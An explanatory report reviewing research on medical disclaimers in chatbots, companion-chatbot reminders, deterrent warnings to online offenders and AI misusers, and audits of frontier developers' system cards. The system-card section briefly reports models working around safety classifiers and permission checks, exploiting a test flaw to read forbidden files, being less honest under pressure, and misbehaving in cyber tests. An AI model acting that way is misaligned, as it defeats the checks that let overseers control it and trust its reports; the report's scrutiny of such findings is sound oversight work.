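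### The decline in medical disclaimers

Models were including fewer disclaimers in their answers during the period when researchers were testing disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive models from five developers 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

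| Year of model | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the table partly compares different companies. But the figure also fell across OpenAI's own models, to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

Sharma and colleagues also submitted 1,500 medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers and about a quarter of its answers on other images, and the four 2025 models average roughly 10%. Disclaimers on images became rarer too, but probably by less than reported.

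Sharma and colleagues' narrow definition excluded advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful to a patient than a statement that the model isn't one. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted both and found at least one in 99% of answers. It also found that modern models were more likely to make explicit referrals in urgent cases.

Disclaimer rates differ widely even between studies that count only explicit statements. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found them in at most 11.7% of answers about mammograms from any version of the same model. Prompt style may be part of the reason. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, GPT-4o included a caution in 1.3% of answers under one style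 of prompt and in around 70% under another. Sharma and colleagues gave every model the same prompts through the API, so their evidence is stronger for a decline than for how often ordinary app users see a disclaimer.

Somewhat newer models do not simply continue the trend. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and others on low back pain. The models gave health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images. Several leading models gave none with images, although each answered only five such questions.

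Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous. As models become more fluent, people may mistake their answers for a clinician's advice and delay treatment or treat themselves wrongly. Models that read images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, but the researchers argue that even an accurate model cannot replace a professional. They want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, suspects a commercial motive. He told O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so increases use.

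The opposing argument is that people had little reason to heed the old disclaimers, which were no more common on riskier answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be deadly. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this in ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, so a user could not have used the disclaimer to tell which answers needed checking.

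For stock sentences, the experiments favour the second argument. They offer some support for Sharma and colleagues' proposal to vary the warning with the case, though a disclaimer on every answer would still cause alarm fatigue. None of these studies shows whether patients made worse decisions as disclaimers disappeared. A developer could find out by restoring disclaimers in a random half of medical conversations and asking users a week later whether they had seen a doctor and what the doctor had said.

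### Reminders that a companion is not human

The companion chatbot laws are based on the idea that people become too attached because they forget what they are talking to. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University dispute this in a 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Laestadius told The Independent that current evidence does not support the idea that reminders would prevent attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them.

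If so, a reminder might encourage people to confide more. According to WUWM (2026), the two researchers worry that users will disclose intimate matters without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer. They also fear that reminders will distress people who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes the most extreme case, in which a reminder that the companion is out of reach in this world could contribute to suicidal thoughts. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message said they wanted to join the chatbot.

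That case shows that such a wish can occur, but not that a reminder caused it. The commentary argues from related research and does not claim that all reminders are harmful. It suggests that the risk depends on the conversation and calls for studies of how and when to give reminders.

Supporters of the laws reply that people can know a fact without keeping it in mind. The New York lawmaker Alex Bores said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. *Tool or Companion?* argues that blurring the line between a tool and a companion puts vulnerable people at risk. Attachment may also make loneliness worse. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four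 countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and this seemed to leave them lonelier over time.

These are good reasons to worry about companion chatbots, but they are not evidence that reminders help. In the closest experiment, by Ibrahim and colleagues, the message "This chatbot is AI, not human" did not change how understood people felt or whether they wanted to return. This is some evidence against Bores's explanation. However, the participants had one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about people who have talked to the same companion for months. The researchers also did not measure distress.

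California's reminder for minors combines a suggestion to take a break with a statement that the companion isn't real. Only the statement is in dispute. The suggestion alone would interrupt a long session without giving a lonely teenager that message. Researchers could test the two messages separately, measuring loneliness, distress and time spent with the chatbot, and carefully monitoring anyone at risk.

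The three-hour interval also limits how much good or harm the reminders can do. A New Yorker who talks to an AI companion for half an hour five times a day may see only one notice, at the start of the first conversation. A Californian teenager with the same habit may never see the periodic reminder.

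## Experiments on warnings meant to deter misuse

A deterrent warning can make people aware of a rule they did not know, lead them to expect to be caught, interrupt them long enough to reconsider, or appeal to what their friends would think. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) describes an advert in which police asked gamers whether they really wanted a prank to stop their friends from playing.

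Warnings can only deter people who don't know the rules, fear the consequences or are still undecided. A fraudster who has spent weeks on a scheme already knows it is illegal. An attacker who works through stolen accounts has little reason to fear losing one of them. Some misuse also comes from automated scripts, with no person reading the warnings.

Timing may matter too. Someone might see a police advert months or seconds before an offence. A chatbot's refusal appears at the moment of the attempt, when criminologists would expect a warning to be most likely to deter.

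### What AI developers tell misusers

Few people are likely to think about a usage policy while they type, so developers also give warnings during use. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. A warned user is supposed to stop breaking the rules, and OpenAI may permanently close the account if the violations continue.

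Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes similar notices. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so the notice goes to the company that built the app, and the person who typed the request may never see it.

A refusal can also name the rule, but many do not. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and found that 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Someone who gets this reply learns that the attempt failed, but not whether the act is illegal or whether anyone is watching. The paper also reports that newer models more often give a reason for refusing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people react less negatively to a refusal with an explanation, but it measured their impressions and not what they did afterwards.

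Repeating a refusal word for word may not help. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) argues that users respond by escalating or ending the conversation, perhaps to try a different chatbot.

Some models warn the user and then comply. *TenetBench* (2026) gave models tasks that conflicted with professional codes of ethics. Of 551 answers that included a warning but no refusal, 400 (73%) still contained the material that broke the code. *Code Red!* (2025) argues that such a warning merely shifts responsibility to the user, who may ignore it.

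No known experiment or company data shows whether any of these messages changes what users do later. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages explain the warnings but do not give the share of warned users who break the rules again. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026 but does not give the number of warnings. The nearest evidence comes from warnings that researchers, charities and police have shown to other kinds of online offenders.

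### Banners on decoy computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments on computers set up for intruders to break into. Some computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder was inside, and others displayed nothing. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

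The warning banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. It had less effect on the length of repeated intrusions into computers with a lot of bandwidth, which are presumably worth more to an attacker. A shorter intrusion may do less damage, but an intruder can copy a file or install a program in minutes.

Later experiments were no more encouraging. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a message about surveillance, and Moneva and Leukfeldt list it among the experiments in which banners had no effect on the number of intrusions. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017) studied what intruders did once inside. The banner made no significant difference to whether they explored the system or changed file permissions, according to the Crime and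 Justice Research Alliance's summary of the research, *David Maimon*.

Critics have objected that researchers cannot tell people from bots in these experiments. If bots made 80% of the repeat intrusions and the banner deterred half of the human intruders, the total would fall by only 10%, which an experiment could easily miss. The null results are therefore weaker evidence about people than they seem. AI developers have a similar problem with automated requests, but they can trace each request to an account.

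The intruders were also probably not the most capable hackers. Maimon thought the findings would apply to most computers but not to government or financial networks. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, reports that those networks attract more sophisticated hackers.

### Messages to people seeking illegal sexual images

Warnings worked better when they reached people before the act. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) built a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Men aged 18 to 32 who tried to visit it, 528 in all, were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group went straight to the landing page, and 60% tried to enter. Another first saw a text warning that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and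 43% tried to enter. The third saw the same text with an animation, and 38% tried to enter.

The text therefore stopped about 28 of every 100 men who would otherwise have continued. The animation may have added nothing, since a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

*Effects of automated messages on internet users*, by Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, reports a similar trial with 419 people who sought out a fake site that claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography. According to Moneva and Leukfeldt, some of the warnings halved the number of visits. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department review of crime prevention research, rates such messages "Effective".

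Random assignment makes this good evidence that a message can turn people away from a particular site. But in the image-sharing trial, a man counted as deterred if he did not click "enter", even if he found another site five minutes later.

The reThink project used warnings on a far larger scale. From February 2021, the pornography site Pornhub showed a warning to British users whose search terms suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that referred these users to an anonymous counselling service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) analysed data up to August 2023, by which time the site had shown about 4.4 million warnings.

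| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, with the chatbot off for most of the month | 0.088% |

Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the project contributed to the fall. But switching off the chatbot reversed only about a third of it, so most of the fall probably had other causes, perhaps including the warning itself. The project had also changed the warning's wording twice in the two months before. Nobody had data from before the first warning, so the evaluation cannot show how much effect the warning had.

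Almost 82% of the 2.18 million sessions with a warning had only one, which Scanlan and colleagues interpret as a sign that people stopped. The evaluation had no comparison group, which makes this much weaker evidence. If 75% of these users would have made only one search that triggered a warning anyway, the warning changed the behaviour of only 7 in 100. The evaluation also tracked browser cookies instead of people, so someone who browsed privately and searched again each day would look like several people who had each stopped.

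Few users accepted the offer of help. Pornhub displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the counselling service's website. Many users who had come looking for illegal material stayed on the site and watched other videos. Scanlan and colleagues could not tell whether these users also looked elsewhere, including on the dark web.

### Police adverts aimed at buyers of attacks

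A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell such attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, so customers need little money or skill. Many customers are young people interested in video games. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts to tell young people searching for booters that the attacks are illegal.

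Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used decoy servers to count attacks on British and American targets. They scaled both series to start at 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the British trend had a slope of 3.2 and the American trend 5.3. While warning adverts ran in Britain, the British slope fell to −0.1 and the American slope rose to 6.8. Attacks on British targets began to grow again in August, about two months after the adverts stopped.

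This study has an important advantage over the trials with fake websites. Its count of attacks still included those by customers who ignored the advert and chose another booter. However, it could miss people who switched to kinds of attack that the decoys did not detect.

Collier and colleagues doubt that fear of punishment explains the result. Booter users commonly believe that the attacks are harmless and effectively legal, and the adverts contradicted this before newcomers had bought anything. The adverts may have had little effect on existing customers.

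Other things were happening in Britain at the time, though. Days before the adverts began, a court sentenced a 19-year-old over a large booter service, and Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that police were also visiting potential offenders at home. The audience was also small. In January 2018 Google displayed the adverts about 12,700 times, and people clicked on them 517 times.

Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven later campaigns in six countries, using the same data source. They compared attacks before and during each campaign with attacks in similar countries without adverts.

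| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands, January to April 2021 | +6% | No |
| Netherlands, August to December 2021 | +30% | Yes |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −27% | No |
| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14% | No |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7% | No |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36% | Yes |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3% | No |

It is hard to believe that the adverts caused a 30% rise in the Netherlands, and equally hard to believe that they caused the fall in Portugal. These results weaken the British finding considerably, but they do not show that adverts are useless. In one booter's records, only 48% of attacks on the Netherlands came from inside the country. If the adverts deterred a fifth of Dutch buyers, attacks on the Netherlands would fall by about 10%, which is too little for most of these comparisons to detect. The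 later campaigns also differed from the British one, as some of their adverts appealed to social disapproval instead of the law.

### Whether the findings apply to AI models

The warnings worked most clearly on people who had not yet committed themselves. Whether similar warnings would help with AI depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with fraud, of whom 950 are opportunists and 50 are determined. A warning that stops 30% of the opportunists and none of the determined reduces the number of people seeking this help by 28.5%. But if the determined cause 90% of the harm, the warning reduces harm by only 3%.

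Deterrent warnings are therefore more promising for offences that many people commit casually, such as making sexual images of an acquaintance, than for attacks on power grids. They could also work where users don't know the law. This supports refusals that name the rule, because a bare refusal doesn't correct a user's belief that an act is legal.

Account notices, which only a model's host can send, are more believable threats than a banner on a decoy computer because they can name the activity the developer detected. After taking down a booter called DigitalStress, the National Crime Agency tried to create a similar impression with the message "We are watching you. Is it worth it?"

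Losing an account is a mild penalty, however, if the user can easily open another. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned an account linked to the person responsible for the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, more than seven months before the attack. OpenAI discovered the perpetrator's second account only after the person's name became public. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the threat of a ban may not deter people much if bans don't reliably keep them out.

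Someone misusing a model can also switch to another company's. After one police takedown in the booter market, attacks recovered within about six weeks as smaller services took over, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*. A warning leaves the original service running and requires less of the customer than a takedown does, so switching should be at least as easy. Driving someone to a weaker model can still reduce harm if that model is much less useful for the crime.

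A developer could partly measure whether warnings deter misuse by blocking prohibited requests from every account that reaches the warning threshold, but sending the warning to only a random half. Reviewers who don't know which accounts were warned could then read later conversations and look for disguised versions of the same requests. Matching payment details would reveal some of the new accounts these users open. If the warned users made fewer open requests but just as many disguised ones, the warning led them to hide their requests.

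The developer's own records would still not show which users had moved to a competitor. To account for them, it would need a count of the offence itself, as in the booter studies. It could introduce warnings in some countries before others and compare the number of reports of AI-generated sexual images that police and hotlines receive in each group. This would work only if its model produced a large enough share of those images for a change to be visible.

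## Audits of the cards that frontier developers publish

Outsiders find it hard to check whether a system card is accurate and complete. At first they could do little more than count what developers disclosed. Since 2025, a few have also compared a company's published claims with its private evidence, which is a much stricter test.

### How the cards grew

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, had 60 pages on the model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them. But in the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the computing power used in training and how it built the training data, citing competition and safety. The 2019 model card proposal had asked for as much detail on training data as possible. From the start, then, system cards covered a model's risks in more detail than how the developer had made it.

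Anthropic's cards have grown fastest. The Claude 4 card had 120 pages in May 2025, the Claude Mythos Preview card had 244 in April 2026, and the Fable 5 card had 319 two months later. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, skipped parts of the Fable 5 card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Fable 5.1 card, from September, is shorter, at about 210 pages.

| Chapter | Pages | Something Anthropic reports there |
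| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 3 | The training data mixed public web text, other public and private datasets, and text written by models |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks, where Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable |
| Cyber | 14 | Results of the exploit tests and attacks on the safeguards described earlier |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | The model answered single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
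| Agentic safety | 13 | It resisted instructions hidden in text better than any earlier Claude model on one outside test |
| Alignment | 49 | In rare cases it worked around safety classifiers or permission checks to finish a user's task |
| Model welfare | 27 | It rated its own circumstances mildly positively, but often added that training might explain this |
| Capabilities | 40 | It beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most tests |

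Many of these findings are unflattering, which is a point in the card's favour. Anthropic also reported that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that during outside testing it had used a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not meant to reach. But the card's description of the training data and process fits on one page. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed.

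The chapter on catastrophic risks matters most for the decision to release, and it depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the few experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as past the first threshold. The evidence on the second was mixed. Biologists who tried to plan an attack with the model's help gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise on crop disease, where every team used the model, the best team of general biologists outscored a team with a specialist on every measure. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the second threshold because it rarely produced new ideas and judged strategy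 poorly.

That conclusion may well be right, but no particular score would have reversed it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the same decision about the next version but complained that such rulings are "a function of vibes", and wanted Anthropic to say what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

The problem gets worse as models reach the top of the available tests. In a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer separated strong models from stronger ones and used simulated people as targets. It has also stopped running some automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of them, and relies more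 on its staff's experience of working with the model. Its staff know the model better than outsiders do, but outsiders cannot repeat that experience as they could repeat a test.

### Stanford's Transparency Index

The broadest audit, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures how much developers disclose. A team led by Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang at Stanford designed the index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the highest scores among the ten companies in the first edition, in 2023, ranged from 47 to 54. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers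 compiled reports for the other six.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
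| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford (2025) summarised the fall as a decline in transparency, but part of it has other causes. The researchers scored four companies for the first time in 2025, and all four did poorly. Among the six companies in every edition, the average went from 36 to 54 to 43, a drop of 11 points since 2024, compared with 17 for the full lists. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team also changed the questions and made points harder to earn, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 11-point drop reflects companies becoming more secretive.

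The rise in 2024 also calls for caution. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that developers released information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items because the researchers asked for it, which is evidence that an audit can itself produce disclosure. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25, though companies that would have scored higher anyway may have been more willing to take part.

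In every edition, developers disclose little about some subjects. In 2024 almost no developers disclosed information about the copyright status of their data, the workers who prepared it or the model's effects after release. In 2025 they disclosed least about training data, computing power and, again, use and impact after release. Information on use and impact is the most important for judging whether cards, warnings or staged access reduce harm, because it would include how often people misuse a model.

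*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose, so a high score does not mean a safe model. It gives a point for a disclosure whether or not the information is true or reassuring, and it counts a fact about energy use as heavily as one about dangerous capabilities. IBM ranked first, though its models are well behind the frontier. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored badly even though they publish their model weights. The large frontier companies cluster in the middle, and the Index suggests that they want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

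The *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared seven frontier developers on safety. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Readers had almost no evidence about whether the other four companies' models were dangerous in this way.

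### Late and missing cards

Three releases in 2025 reached the public without a card. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* mentions one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5. It also mentions Llama 4, for which Meta never released a technical report.

| Model | Release | Card | The company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Mid-April, six pages | The release was experimental |
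| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None at release | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | None given at launch |

Google's explanation is weak, because anyone could use the "experimental" model. British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a promise made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to report on its models' risks. OpenAI's argument was better, because GPT-4.1 was less capable than the company's reasoning models and so unlikely to pose a new danger. But OpenAI alone decided what counted as frontier, and outsiders had no card to check that judgement against. In May it partly filled the gap with a web page of regularly updated safety results. A safety adviser to xAI said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission.

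No one has linked any harm to these delays. But a customer who adopted Grok 4 in July did so without xAI's account of its risks, and any serious warning in the card would have come six weeks too late. Publication was voluntary at the time of all three cases.

### What the law now requires

Publication is no longer entirely voluntary. Two sets of rules are in force and a third is due to follow in January 2027.

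| Rules | In force | What the public gets | What the authorities get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A summary of the training content, and a shortened safety report where it helps people assess or reduce risk | A full safety report, normally before the model goes on the EU market, and reports of serious incidents |
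| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model no later than its release | Summaries of risk from internal use, every three months by default, and critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | Critical incidents within 72 hours |

Signing the EU code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Under the code, regulators get much more information than the public does. A developer can satisfy it with a detailed private report and a short public one, or in some cases no public one.

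SB 53 comes closer to requiring a system card. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part, though they do not have to hire any. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, though the publicity would probably hurt a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic more than the penalty would.

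These rules would make the excuses of 2025 harder to use. California's threshold depends on computing power, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling a model non-frontier, although outsiders usually don't know how much a model used. Calling a model "experimental" would not help if it is open to everyone, but it might help with a small preview, because the law does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

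The laws may also make cards more alike. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that it meets both the Californian law and the EU code through a single compliance framework, and it assesses the model against that framework's tiers as well as its own policy's thresholds. But a company can still misjudge the risk even if it publishes every required document on time.

### Comparing the claims with private evidence

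Developers test their own models, choose which results to publish and profit from the release. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the Fable 5.1 card. The card's summary says that outside testing by the evaluation group METR was consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR's own statement in the card is more guarded. METR had worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and had ten business days of access to run three tests of its own. It did think the model fell short of expert judgement in research, but added that its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold.

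Some claims in the cards have not lasted long. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote in the card for Opus 5 that it rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low and saw no new concerning properties in Opus 5. In August, in a 186-page risk report on all its models, it raised its overall rating of this risk to low, citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by the security writer at ai.rud.is, points out a second revision. Anthropic had discovered a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Readers of the cards from those months had relied on a description of the safeguards that Anthropic did not know was incomplete.

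Both corrections came from Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the August report as moderately good news because the company had voluntarily disclosed alarming things. That reading assumes it had not left out the worst.

The most informative check concerned the speed of AI research inside Anthropic. The company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and automation of the research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

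*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version, which METR was able to read, differed from the public one. Anthropic's central private estimate of the speed-up was just under two times. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that the speed-up was 1.97 times by one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

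The public sentence was not false if the best estimate was 1.97. But with this much uncertainty, the true figure could easily have been on either side of the line, and the public wording hid how close the company thought it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk and found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

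Anthropic repeated its position in the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September, reporting no sustained doubling due to AI and interpreting the strong results since Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that had moved the whole trend upward. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came to a different view two months later. Its main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When the data included newer unreleased models, a lasting change of pace looked more plausible than a single jump.

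METR's figure is imprecise. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's team was also not unanimous. The review therefore does not prove that the card was wrong, but it shows that the company's private evidence supported much less confidence than a reader of the public documents would have had.

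Mowshowitz objected that the next card, published for version 5.2 on 9 November, still did not treat the threshold as crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, so a company can consistently say that the threshold applies even though the current model does not show acceleration. Still, someone who read only the card could have missed that Anthropic considered the threshold met.

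### What embedded evaluators can check

Defenders of the current system can answer that it caught this problem. Anthropic gave METR access and did not stop it from disagreeing publicly. METR's access has also widened considerably. For METR (2025), a review of a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and both sides revised their documents several times. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly, with some gaps in the analysis. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was more critical, finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result.

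For the assessment published in November, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on training, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Evaluators under the newer terms may at least disclose when the company has removed something and whether it mattered. This is a real check and a substantial change from the earlier reviews. As recently as October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal report alone, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but a veto can influence a reviewer even if it is never used.

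In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them.

Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publicly explaining how to speed it up could add to the danger. But a company protecting a commercial secret would give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose each redaction served. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the deeper objection that an evaluator's private verdict is just one more opinion. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but no such rules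 exist for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. Other researchers need to see the evidence so they can develop better methods.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The objection is strongest for loss of control, where the methods are least settled, and weaker for claims that an evaluator could confirm by rerunning a test, such as "the classifier blocked 46 of 50 attacks". Where publication would be harmful, a government could still read the full evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena it.

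These checks are also less useful because they come late. METR's review appeared almost four months after 15 July, the date that the August report described, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 in the meantime. A review published this late can correct the record but is no help to anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch.

### Whether disclosure should follow releases

Some critics think that the timing problem comes from attaching cards to releases. A company may use a model for months before the public can, or never release it at all. In the August report, Anthropic discussed two models, "Model 1" and "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Neither would get a system card if cards were required only at launch. If a model helps to build its successor, as the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argued, some of the risk begins with internal use.

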